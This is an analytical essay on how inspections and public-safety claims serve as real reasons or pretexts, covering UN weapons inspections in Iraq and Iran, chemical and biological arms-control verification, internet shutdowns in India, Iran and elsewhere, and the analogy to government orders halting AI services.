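A claim about hidden weapons is easier to check than a prediction of what an army will do, such as the guess Western ministers had to make in March 2011 about Gaddafi's army in Benghazi. Weapons factories leave physical traces that inspectors can look for. Inspections can therefore expose a false reason for war, but they can also help a government create one. The government may use inspectors as cover for spies, demand inspections on terms it expects the other side to refuse, or cite inspectors' findings to justify an attack it had already planned. The inspected state can cheat too, by calling inspectors spies when they get close to something it is hiding.

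### How UNSCOM disarmed Iraq

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile work. It left the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to bombs. Trade sanctions were to stay until the inspectors reported that Iraq had complied.

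The inspectors checked Iraq's weapons declarations using suppliers' invoices, soil samples, interviews and surprise visits. They supervised the destruction of illegal weapons and then installed cameras and sensors in factories that could have made more. By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It had also accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union.

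Iraq lied to the inspectors throughout. Until July 1995 it denied having made biological weapons, and it admitted to making them only after UNSCOM had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could use. In 1996 inspectors blew up Al Hakam, a plant where Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin while claiming to make animal feed.

Iraq also accused the inspectors of spying. In September 1991 a team in Baghdad found papers describing a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for four days and accused its leader, the American David Kay, of working for the CIA. The papers were genuine, whether or not the accusation was true. North Korea, which tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, made a similar accusation in 1993, when the IAEA used American satellite photographs to argue for a visit to two suspected nuclear waste sites. The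 government called them military sites, accused the agency of serving the United States and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Spying through UNSCOM

UNSCOM had few staff of its own and relied on governments for most of its inspectors and for intelligence. According to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was also listening to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how security units moved forbidden material before inspections. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings made for the inspections might also reveal his location to others.

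On 6 January 1999, *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) reported that, according to confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, he had evidence he considered convincing that UNSCOM's inspectors had helped collect intelligence the United States used in its efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether his team had facilitated spying (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). American officials admitted that they had received intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspectors' mission (Lippman and Goshko, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, 1999).

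*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that for nearly three years the United States intermittently monitored the coded radio communications of Saddam's innermost security forces, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. UNSCOM knew about the operation and had its own reasons for it. This is a case of mandate drift, because the search for hidden weapons was real but the results also served a campaign against the regime.

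The second operation was worse. In March 1999, Gellman reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that American agencies had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the agencies spied through rigged equipment that was installed in 1996 to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The operation targeted Iraqi military communications, and UNSCOM neither authorised it nor benefited from it. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, which is hard to believe of an operation that UNSCOM did not know about.

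By then the inspectors had left Iraq. In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing them, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing while the Security Council was discussing the report. Their stated aim was to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes. William Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, counted about a hundred targets. About 13 were related to chemical or biological weapons or missiles, while about half belonged to the regime's apparatus of palaces, guards and secret police. Butler's findings on obstruction were broadly accurate, but the choice of targets suggests the attackers also had another purpose. Iraq never let UNSCOM return after the bombing.

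### The new inspectorate and the ultimatum

A UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, and that monitoring serve only the Council's resolutions. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN and drew UN salaries. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return. A college of outside commissioners advised him and reviewed his quarterly reports to the Council. These rules made it harder for a government to run its own operation inside the inspectorate, although UNMOVIC still had to rely on foreign intelligence for tips.

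For almost three years Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors, and some officials hoped it would keep refusing. Austria-Hungary had also sought a refusal in July 1914, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, when its ministers agreed to send Serbia demands so far-reaching that it would have to reject them. One was that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the investigation of the assassination on Serbian soil. Serbia accepted most of the demands but refused that one, and Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

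According to leaked minutes of a meeting of British ministers and officials on 23 July 2002, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported that Washington now saw military action as inevitable. The foreign secretary suggested an ultimatum to Saddam Hussein to let UN weapons inspectors back in, which would help with the legal case for force, and Tony Blair said it would make a big difference if Saddam refused. But the participants also discussed what would happen if Saddam used chemical or biological weapons on the first day of a war, so they seem to have believed he had them, even though they were looking for a refusal.

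In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and demanded immediate access to any site. Saddam accepted, and UNMOVIC inspectors began work on 27 November. Iraq now had to prove that it had no banned weapons, which was difficult because it had destroyed many of them in 1991 in secret and without keeping proper records.

### The case for war and what the inspectors found

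Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. On 7 March, Blix and the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, gave their last major reports before the war. After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to search for the weapons. The group published its main findings in the autumn of 2004.

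| Subject | American claims | Inspectors, early 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges and had sought uranium in Africa | The tubes were for rockets, the documents about uranium from Niger were fakes, and there was no sign of a revived programme | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
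| Chemical | Iraq had at least 100 tons of agent | They found no stockpile, but Iraq had not accounted for some 6,500 bombs | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and only old munitions remained |
| Biological | Iraq had at least seven mobile factories | They found no evidence of mobile factories, but doubts about old anthrax stocks remained | There were no mobile factories, and Iraq probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 or 1992 |
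| Missiles | Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, and Iraq had begun to destroy them | There were no Scuds, but Iraq was working on other missiles beyond the limit |

The inspectors did not clear Iraq. In January Blix told the Council that Iraq seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and he listed weapons that Iraq could not account for. Blix treated these gaps as open questions, but Powell treated many of them as evidence of stockpiles. On 7 March Blix said that resolving the key remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years. The invasion began thirteen days later, without the further resolution that Britain had sought from the Council.

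The belief that Iraq had some chemical weapons was probably an honest mistake rather than a pretext. French and German intelligence services also suspected it, and American troops invaded in chemical protection suits. The Survey Group found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and that he had kept some ambiguity about whether he had weapons because he feared Iran. The nuclear claim is harder to defend. ElBaradei's staff had tested the main evidence for it and found it wrong while the invasion could still be called off, but the American government dismissed their findings.

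American officials also had other motives. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in May 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons as the core reason because everyone could agree on it. A British public inquiry concluded in 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented the intelligence with unjustified certainty. Most likely, the governments had mixed motives and sincerely believed in a threat, but had decided to act before testing it. Four months of inspections had produced a more accurate account than years of secret intelligence, but nothing obliged the governments to wait for the inspectors to finish.

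### Iran: the June 2025 resolution and the strikes

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. It accepted tighter limits in a 2015 deal with six powers. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60% purity. Power stations typically need less than 5% and weapons about 90%.

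On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board, a body of 35 governments, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns undeclared nuclear material at three sites, which the agency had linked to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board noted that Iran had cleaned up locations and given inaccurate explanations, so the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it stated its support for the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States. It put off deciding when to send a formal report to the Security Council. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution and eleven members abstained, DW reported, and Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

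Israel attacked Iran the next day, hitting nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* quotes the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as saying that unless someone stopped Iran, it could build a nuclear weapon "in a very short time". The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June and said it was defending Israel. Iran replied in a letter to the United Nations (2025) that preventive force without an actual armed attack is aggression.

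Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused the IAEA of complicity. He was responding to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, who had said it had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, according to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*. Baghaei thought this admission came too late. Dawn quoted his claim that the agency's "biased" report had led to the resolution, which Israel then used as a "final pretext".

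The accusation is half right. The resolution did not cause the attack. According to *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025), the attack had apparently been long in the making, with Israel waiting for the American talks and hoping for American support. The undeclared uranium was real, and the timing does not prove that the IAEA distorted its findings. But the findings could not justify a war. Early in 2025, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran could make weapons-grade uranium within days, but would need at least a year to fit it into a missile warhead and had not decided to build one. *Indefensible* (Just Security, 2025) notes that the Board itself had said Iran's failures raised questions for the Security Council.

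Israel's defenders have a stronger case if they rely on Iran's conduct instead of the resolution. Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024 and supplied weapons to groups that were attacking Israel. It also held uranium enriched close to weapons grade, for which it had little civilian need. Some lawyers argue that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, although Israel would still have had to show that strikes on this scale were necessary and proportionate.

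### Inspectors shut out, and a second war

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In August Iran proposed that inspectors request access to undamaged sites case by case. The IAEA replied that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement, but offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the two sides reached an arrangement in September, which Iran cancelled after the IAEA Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran in November.

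On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In his address, published in CTV News' *Read US President Trump's statement on Iran in full*, Trump said the objective was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime". He said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but that Iran had tried to rebuild it and that Iranian missiles could soon reach America. He also cited decades of attacks by Iran and the groups it supports, and told Iranians to "take over your government". Israel called the war a pre-emptive defence against Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Iran denied seeking nuclear weapons and said it was the victim of aggression.

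Trump was open about wanting a new government in Iran as well as about the nuclear threat, so the nuclear claim did not hide that aim. The claim that the threat was "imminent" is more doubtful. The Pentagon's own intelligence agency had estimated that Iran could not have a missile able to reach the United States until 2035, and American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days before the attack. In 2003 ElBaradei could send inspectors to look at Iraq's aluminium tubes, but Iran let no inspector visit its bombed sites to check whether it was rebuilding there. Its refusal removed the best available check on a claim that the United States used against it.

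The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that on 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full access. A week later the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. Fighting resumed on 8 July. In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not visit damaged sites without an approved wartime protocol, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

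By November 2026 the agency had gone seventeen months without verifying 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which it would normally check every month. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that the agency did not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant was. Inspectors had been due to visit it on the day the 2025 strikes began. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), Grossi told the Board that the agency's only inspections that quarter were at the Bushehr power station. At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran would confuse the victim with the aggressor. On 29 November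 Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026), he called the suspension a wartime security measure that had nothing to do with secrecy.

Iran's security argument for refusing inspections is strong for the stockpile, because an inspector's report on its location would help anyone planning to bomb it. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. The argument is much weaker for the plants at Fordow and Natanz, because the attackers already know where they are. A government that only feared another strike could let inspectors into those plants first, and the IAEA has suggested gradual steps. Iran's refusal to do so is some evidence that it wants the uncertainty for its own sake, although it may be holding back access to trade for an end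 to the threats.

### Confidentiality in nuclear inspections

A standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets and any other confidential information it learns. Inspectors may not take instructions from their own governments. The agency may pass details only to the Board and to staff who need them, and it may publish a summary only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. A state can have inspectors examine especially sensitive design papers on its own premises rather than send copies to Vienna. It can also reject individual inspectors.

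Iran has used these protections in ways that are hard to judge from outside. On 14 May 2025 two inspectors at Fordow kept some pages describing the plant's interior and took them to Vienna. The IAEA called this an oversight, returned the pages twelve days later and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. The United States bombed Fordow the following month. Iran had reason to be angry about the lapse, but nobody has shown that the pages reached the attackers. Iran barred the two inspectors, which the agency called unjustified. It had already barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country in September 2023, so it has a record of using its right to reject inspectors to weaken inspections.

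Even if every inspector obeys the rules, the United States and Israel receive the IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran as member states. The agency has to tell governments what it finds so that they can act on violations, but it cannot control how they use the information.

### Challenge inspection and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed protection against abusive inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that members have declared. Any member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the suspected site can be anywhere on the other member's territory.

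The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a member ask for clarification before requesting an inspection, but does not require it. A request must name the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The OPCW's *Executive Council* notes that this takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it, a state that is hiding something cannot block it with only a few allies. However, the rule also allows an accuser with ten reliable allies on the Council to push through a weak request.

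The accused state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and has no right to refuse the inspection. Within twelve hours of the team's arrival, it must start recording vehicles that leave the site, and within 108 hours it must let the inspectors inside. An observer from the accusing state may accompany the team only if the accused state agrees.

Inside, the host can use managed access, a set of rules that lets it shield secrets unrelated to the question being checked. It may put away papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It may also let inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random, or limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. Australia put managed access into national law before the treaty took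 effect (Australian Government, 1994). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar idea for AI data centres, where audits would reveal whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing.

Afterwards, the Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and decides whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. An abusive accuser may have to pay some or all of the costs. This is a mild penalty for a rich country, though an official finding of abuse would also embarrass it.

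No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these protections work. Governments have accused one another of violations, but a request would expose some of their intelligence, could provoke a request in return, and might end with inspectors finding nothing. The United States has also weakened the treaty's ban on refusals. A 1998 law lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security, and it works like a self-judging clause because the president decides what counts as a threat.

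### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories, routine visits, and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no changes to the text could make it acceptable.

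Mahley first objected that the protocol would not catch cheats. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, and its operators can clean it before inspectors arrive. UNSCOM's experience partly supports this, because UNSCOM had much greater powers than the protocol offered and still took four years to get an admission from Iraq. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The second objection was that inspectors could expose drug companies' secrets and American defences against biological attack. The draft included managed access, but the Bush administration thought this gave too little protection. The administration's third concern was that other countries would use the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment.

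Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet might violate the Convention. Critics suspected that the government had rejected the protocol to avoid questions about such work. The government had openly given the protection of biodefence as a reason, but other governments could not properly judge that reason without knowing what it was protecting.

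Member states never adopted the protocol. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States was financing military biological laboratories there. Russia later asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, but the Council rejected the request in November, with only Russia and China in favour. Russia's evidence was thin, and the laboratories were part of a public health programme that the United States had openly funded for years, but there was no standing inspectorate to investigate the claim.

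## Internet shutdowns ordered in the name of public safety

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption that makes internet or phone services unusable for a particular population or place. It may affect a whole country, one district, or a single service such as WhatsApp. A government can cut off its own citizens in an evening, without having to deal with other states as it would to invade or inspect another country. Officials usually say they are protecting the public, and sometimes they have reason to, because rumours spread by phone have set off killings.

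### From the order to the switch

A shutdown usually begins when a ministry, a regulator or the police order network operators to stop specific services in a specific area. The operators' engineers can cut mobile data in one district by disabling it on the masts there, and ordinary calls can still work. They can block a single service by refusing to carry traffic to its internet addresses. They can also throttle every connection, slowing it until pictures and video no longer load.

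Network operators can disconnect a whole country in two main ways. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. Operators can withdraw those announcements, leaving the rest of the world with no route in, or they can keep the announcements in place and discard the data at the border.

Telecom operators rarely refuse shutdown orders. Access Now's *Five excuses governments (ab)use to justify internet shutdowns* points out that licence terms can compel a company to obey even an order with no basis in law. When Egypt cut its networks during the January 2011 uprising, Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. Local staff can also go to prison if an operator refuses, and the state owns some operators outright. After the February 2021 coup in Myanmar, the Norwegian company Telenor published the military's blocking orders for two weeks, then announced that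 it could no longer do so. It sold its business there the following year. Operators can still criticise shutdowns in general terms, as Vodafone did in a September 2026 report arguing that shutdowns often fail to achieve what governments want.

### What the counts measure

The best-known count comes from Access Now, a digital rights organisation that leads a worldwide campaign against shutdowns. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before and the most since the count began in 2016. Armed conflict triggered 125, protests and political instability 64, elections 12 and school exams 11. Some shutdowns were counted under two headings.

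Access Now's *#KeepItOn Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project* counts a disruption as a shutdown if it lasts more than an hour and researchers can attribute it to a deliberate act, using traffic measurements, government orders, news reports and local partners. It includes blocks on messaging platforms and air strikes on telecoms equipment, and it counts a block that lasts for years once in every year. It counts a series of cuts under one decision as a single shutdown, so Iraq's exam shutdowns in 2025 count as six, although the network went down nationwide 36 times.

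Shutdown counts vary widely with the counting rules. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, while Access Now lists 11. For 2024, however, the Internet Society found only 133 shutdowns of all kinds, less than half of Access Now's total. Either count can show roughly where and why shutdowns happen, but a rise as small as Access Now's, from 304 to 313, means little.

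### Official reasons and actual triggers

Access Now records the government's stated reason for a shutdown separately from the event its researchers believe triggered it. Taye compared the two for 2019 in *Targeted, Cut Off, and Left in the Dark*. Governments acknowledged 116 of that year's 213 shutdowns. They attributed 33 to false news, hate speech or incitement, 30 to "precautionary measures", 24 to public safety and 14 to national security. Protests were the most common trigger, followed by military action, mostly in India. Taye concluded that the official reasons rarely matched the real causes, and that "public safety" could mean the government expected a demonstration. Similarly, in 2018, governments that cited false news or rumours were often responding to protests, elections, communal violence or militant activity, according to Dawn's *India tops world with most internet shutdowns*.

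This comparison is weaker evidence than Taye suggests, because a government can shut down the internet in response to a protest and also be acting for public safety, since some protests turn into riots. Access Now also opposes every shutdown on principle, and its researchers decide what triggered each one.

A government's failure to acknowledge a shutdown is better evidence of a pretext. Rosson and Anthonio found that governments outside India publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns they imposed during protests in 2025. Officials who thought they were saving lives would have good reason to announce a shutdown, if only so that people could find another way to call an ambulance.

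Governments that shut down the internet during exams seem to do so for the reason they give, which is to prevent cheating. Iraq cuts its network for about two hours a day during the exam season, and nothing suggests that it has another purpose. But disconnecting a whole country to stop some pupils from cheating is overbroad. The Internet Society notes that pupils can also cheat with an ordinary phone call and a hidden earpiece. Jordan and Algeria use a milder measure, blocking only messaging apps during exams.

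Russia's shutdowns are harder to judge. In 2025 its authorities repeatedly cut mobile internet in almost every region, saying this defended against Ukrainian drones. Rosson and Anthonio object that drones do not strictly need mobile internet and that many of the cuts came in places without drone attacks. However, Ukraine steered drones over Russian mobile networks when it struck several air bases that June, and a sensible precaution will often cover places that nobody attacks. The drone threat is a much weaker justification for Russia's nationwide blocks on WhatsApp and Signal, which also apply on home broadband.

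### Iran in 2026

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in Tehran on 28 December 2025 and spread across the country. According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), people's phones at first seemed connected, but their apps would not load. On 8 January the connection failed altogether, and by 22:15 traffic between Iran and the outside world had fallen to almost nothing.

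*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) explains how the government cut the country off. Iranian operators depend on a state company for their links abroad. That company left 80 to 88 percent of Iran's address blocks announced to the rest of the internet but discarded traffic at its gateway, so Iran still looked connected to anyone who watched only the announcements. Daily internet scans found about 935,000 Iranian machines before the shutdown and 19,000 on 24 January. State, commercial and mobile networks each lost between 94 and 99 percent of their visible machines, which suggests that the shutdown was controlled centrally. Private operators could not refuse, because the shutdown did not require their agreement. A separate domestic network keeps essential services running inside Iran, which makes a long shutdown easier for the government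 to sustain.

While the country was offline, security forces killed thousands of people. Rosson and Anthonio cite a rights group's count of 7,002 confirmed deaths by 12 February, including some members of the security forces, with 11,730 more cases under investigation. The government admitted to about 3,100 deaths and blamed terrorists backed from abroad. If it believed that, it had good reason to let people share footage of the attacks, but it cut off the people who were filming. Good Authority reports that the government's shutdown during earlier protests led to a huge initial undercount of the dead, and that the government probably wanted to avoid the worldwide attention the 2009 protests had received. The security claim in January 2026 was most likely a pretext for hampering the protests and hiding how the state put them down.

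The Iranian government restored access on 25 January and cut it again after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The second cut was complete by 1 March and lasted 86 days. The security argument for it was much stronger. During the war of June 2025, a government spokesperson had called a similar cut a response to Israeli cyberattacks, and closing the international gateway keeps out some attackers while domestic services continue to run. But Iran was also using shutdowns to build a system it wanted anyway. Rosson and Anthonio describe plans for different levels of internet access for different users, lists of permitted websites, and pressure to move to Iranian messaging apps. The wartime cut probably had mixed motives, and it became harder to explain as defence the longer it lasted.

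### India's legal safeguards

India has some of the most detailed rules on internet shutdowns of any country that often orders them, so it is a good test of whether rules help. In August 2019 the government cut phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir as it revoked the region's autonomy. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in the Supreme Court.

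India's Supreme Court ruled on 10 January 2020 that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet, and that officials may suspend access only when this is necessary and no less intrusive measure would work. The government had argued that it lacked the technology to block only the dangerous sites. The judges replied that accepting this argument would let the government block the whole internet every time. They banned indefinite suspensions, ordered officials to publish every shutdown order, and required a committee to review each order within seven working days of its previous review.

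India's Supreme Court told the officials who had imposed the Kashmir shutdown to review their own orders, but did not decide whether the shutdown was lawful. Taye records that Kashmiris then got slow 2G connections and a list of approved websites. In May 2020 the court faced a second challenge and referred the question to three senior civil servants. Fast mobile internet returned in February 2021, after some 550 days of restrictions, which the Internet Society calls the longest shutdown in a democracy.

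Indian states have often failed in their duty to publish shutdown orders. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian group, found in 2023 that 18 states had shut down the internet in the previous three years and that 11 of them had not published their orders. In 2021 a parliamentary committee complained that the national government kept no records of the states' shutdowns. Publication has still helped where it has happened. Access Now says it can document so many Indian shutdowns partly because courts have made officials publish their orders, and lawyers can hardly challenge an order they haven't seen. In 2022 the Calcutta High Court suspended a shutdown that West Bengal had ordered during school exams.

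Since November 2020, each order has also been limited to fifteen days, but officials can sign another one the next day. When ethnic violence broke out in Manipur in May 2023, the state government repeatedly renewed short orders and kept mobile internet off for most of seven months. On 4 May, a mob there stripped two women and paraded them naked. The police received a complaint within weeks but made their first arrests only in July, after a video of the attack had spread despite the shutdown and caused a national outcry.

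The review committee should stop this kind of serial renewal, but its members are senior officials of the same government that issues the orders. The parliamentary committee recommended adding outsiders such as retired judges, but new rules in 2024 kept the membership to officials. The reviews have mostly stayed secret, so the public cannot tell how often a committee has overturned an order.

Access Now's count for India fell from 121 shutdowns in 2019 to 65 in 2025, the lowest since 2017. The court's ruling may have contributed to the decline, but the decline alone does not prove that it did. The count also does not measure how long the shutdowns lasted.

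### Do shutdowns reduce violence?

The political scientist Jan Rydzak tested the claim that shutdowns protect public safety in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), using records of about 23,000 protests across India's 36 states and territories in 2016. Rydzak compared the day-by-day course of protests with and without a shutdown. Violence grew more with each successive day under a shutdown, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs far more coordination than a riot, so a shutdown hampers the organisers who would have kept people calm.

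Officials tend to cut the internet where they already expect trouble, and those places might have become more violent anyway. Tracking each protest over several days only partly corrects for this. The study is therefore weak evidence that shutdowns cause violence, though it is decent evidence that they don't reliably prevent it.

The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied Syria's civil war in *Pulling the Plug* (2015). She compared the daily number of documented killings by government forces with the dates of network outages. The forces killed significantly more people during outages, especially in areas where they were fighting armed rebels.

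Gohdes also compared separate lists of the dead to test whether the Syrian government was using outages to hide killings. If two independent lists have 100 names each and share 50, each list has caught about half of the deaths, so the true total is around 200. The comparison showed no sign that a larger share of deaths went unrecorded during outages. Gohdes concluded that the outages were part of military offensives against the opposition. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with protecting the public, even though an offensive planned in advance could explain both the outage and the killings.

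The Syrian finding does not rule out concealment in Iran. Syrian groups collected names of the dead for years and could fill the gaps later, but a government facing a short uprising may only need to delay the count until the world loses interest. Shutdowns can also create the unrest they are supposed to prevent. Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025 because they had not registered with the government. More than 75 people died in the mass protests that followed, and the prime minister resigned after lifting the ban.

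### The case for stopping a rumour

Governments have a better argument for a shutdown when a false message is about to get people killed. In 2013 a video circulated in the Indian district of Muzaffarnagar that seemed to show Muslims murdering two Hindu youths. It showed a lynching in Pakistan three years earlier. More than sixty people died in the riots in Muzaffarnagar. In Sri Lanka in March 2018, mobs attacked Muslim homes and shops after months of incitement on Facebook that the company had done little about. The government blocked Facebook and several messaging apps for about a week, and Facebook later apologised for its part in the violence.

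An official in that position has hours to act and cannot recall a message that thousands of people have already forwarded. Blocking selected accounts requires help from the company that runs the service, which may come too late. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, defended the Kashmir shutdown on similar grounds in 2019, asking how the government could have cut off militants from their handlers while leaving the internet on for everyone else.

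Rydzak's result does not refute this argument, because it is an average over all kinds of protest. Cutting off one town for a few hours after a false report of a murder might work better than average, but nobody has shown that it does. Poynter (2019) found no empirical evidence that shutdowns work against false news. Rumours also travel by word of mouth, and a shutdown stops the police and the supposed victims from denying them online. There are milder measures too. India restricted bulk text messages for two weeks in 2012, when rumours of attacks made thousands of migrants flee Bangalore, and WhatsApp limited forwarding in India in 2018 after a series of lynchings. The case for a shutdown is strongest while the police are still on their way to a riot, and it gives almost no support to cutting off Kashmir for a year and a half.

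### From networks to AI services

An order to stop an AI service would resemble an internet shutdown in that a government would be telling a private company to turn something off, often on the basis of secret evidence. Most AI developers do not need a licence to operate, though some proposed powers to halt AI training would change that. Chips that a government could disable remotely would give it control similar to Iran's over its internet gateway. India's experience with publishing shutdown orders, limiting their duration and having insiders review them applies to AI orders with little change.

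Ordering a company to stop one AI model would usually harm bystanders less than an internet shutdown does. A shutdown cuts off everyone in the area, including the journalists who would report it and the lawyers who would challenge it. If a government stops one AI model, the developer can still go to court and newspapers can still write about it. A stop order can also fit the threat better, because an AI model that helps people break into hospital computers may itself be the danger, while the internet does not cause a riot by itself. But the order would reach only the copies that the developer controls. If the developer has published the model, anyone with suitable hardware can keep running it.

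On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority published its reasons, including a data leak and a lack of age checks, and then listed the changes OpenAI had to make. The service returned on 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around blocks. Businesses depend far more on AI now, so a similar order would probably disrupt them more.

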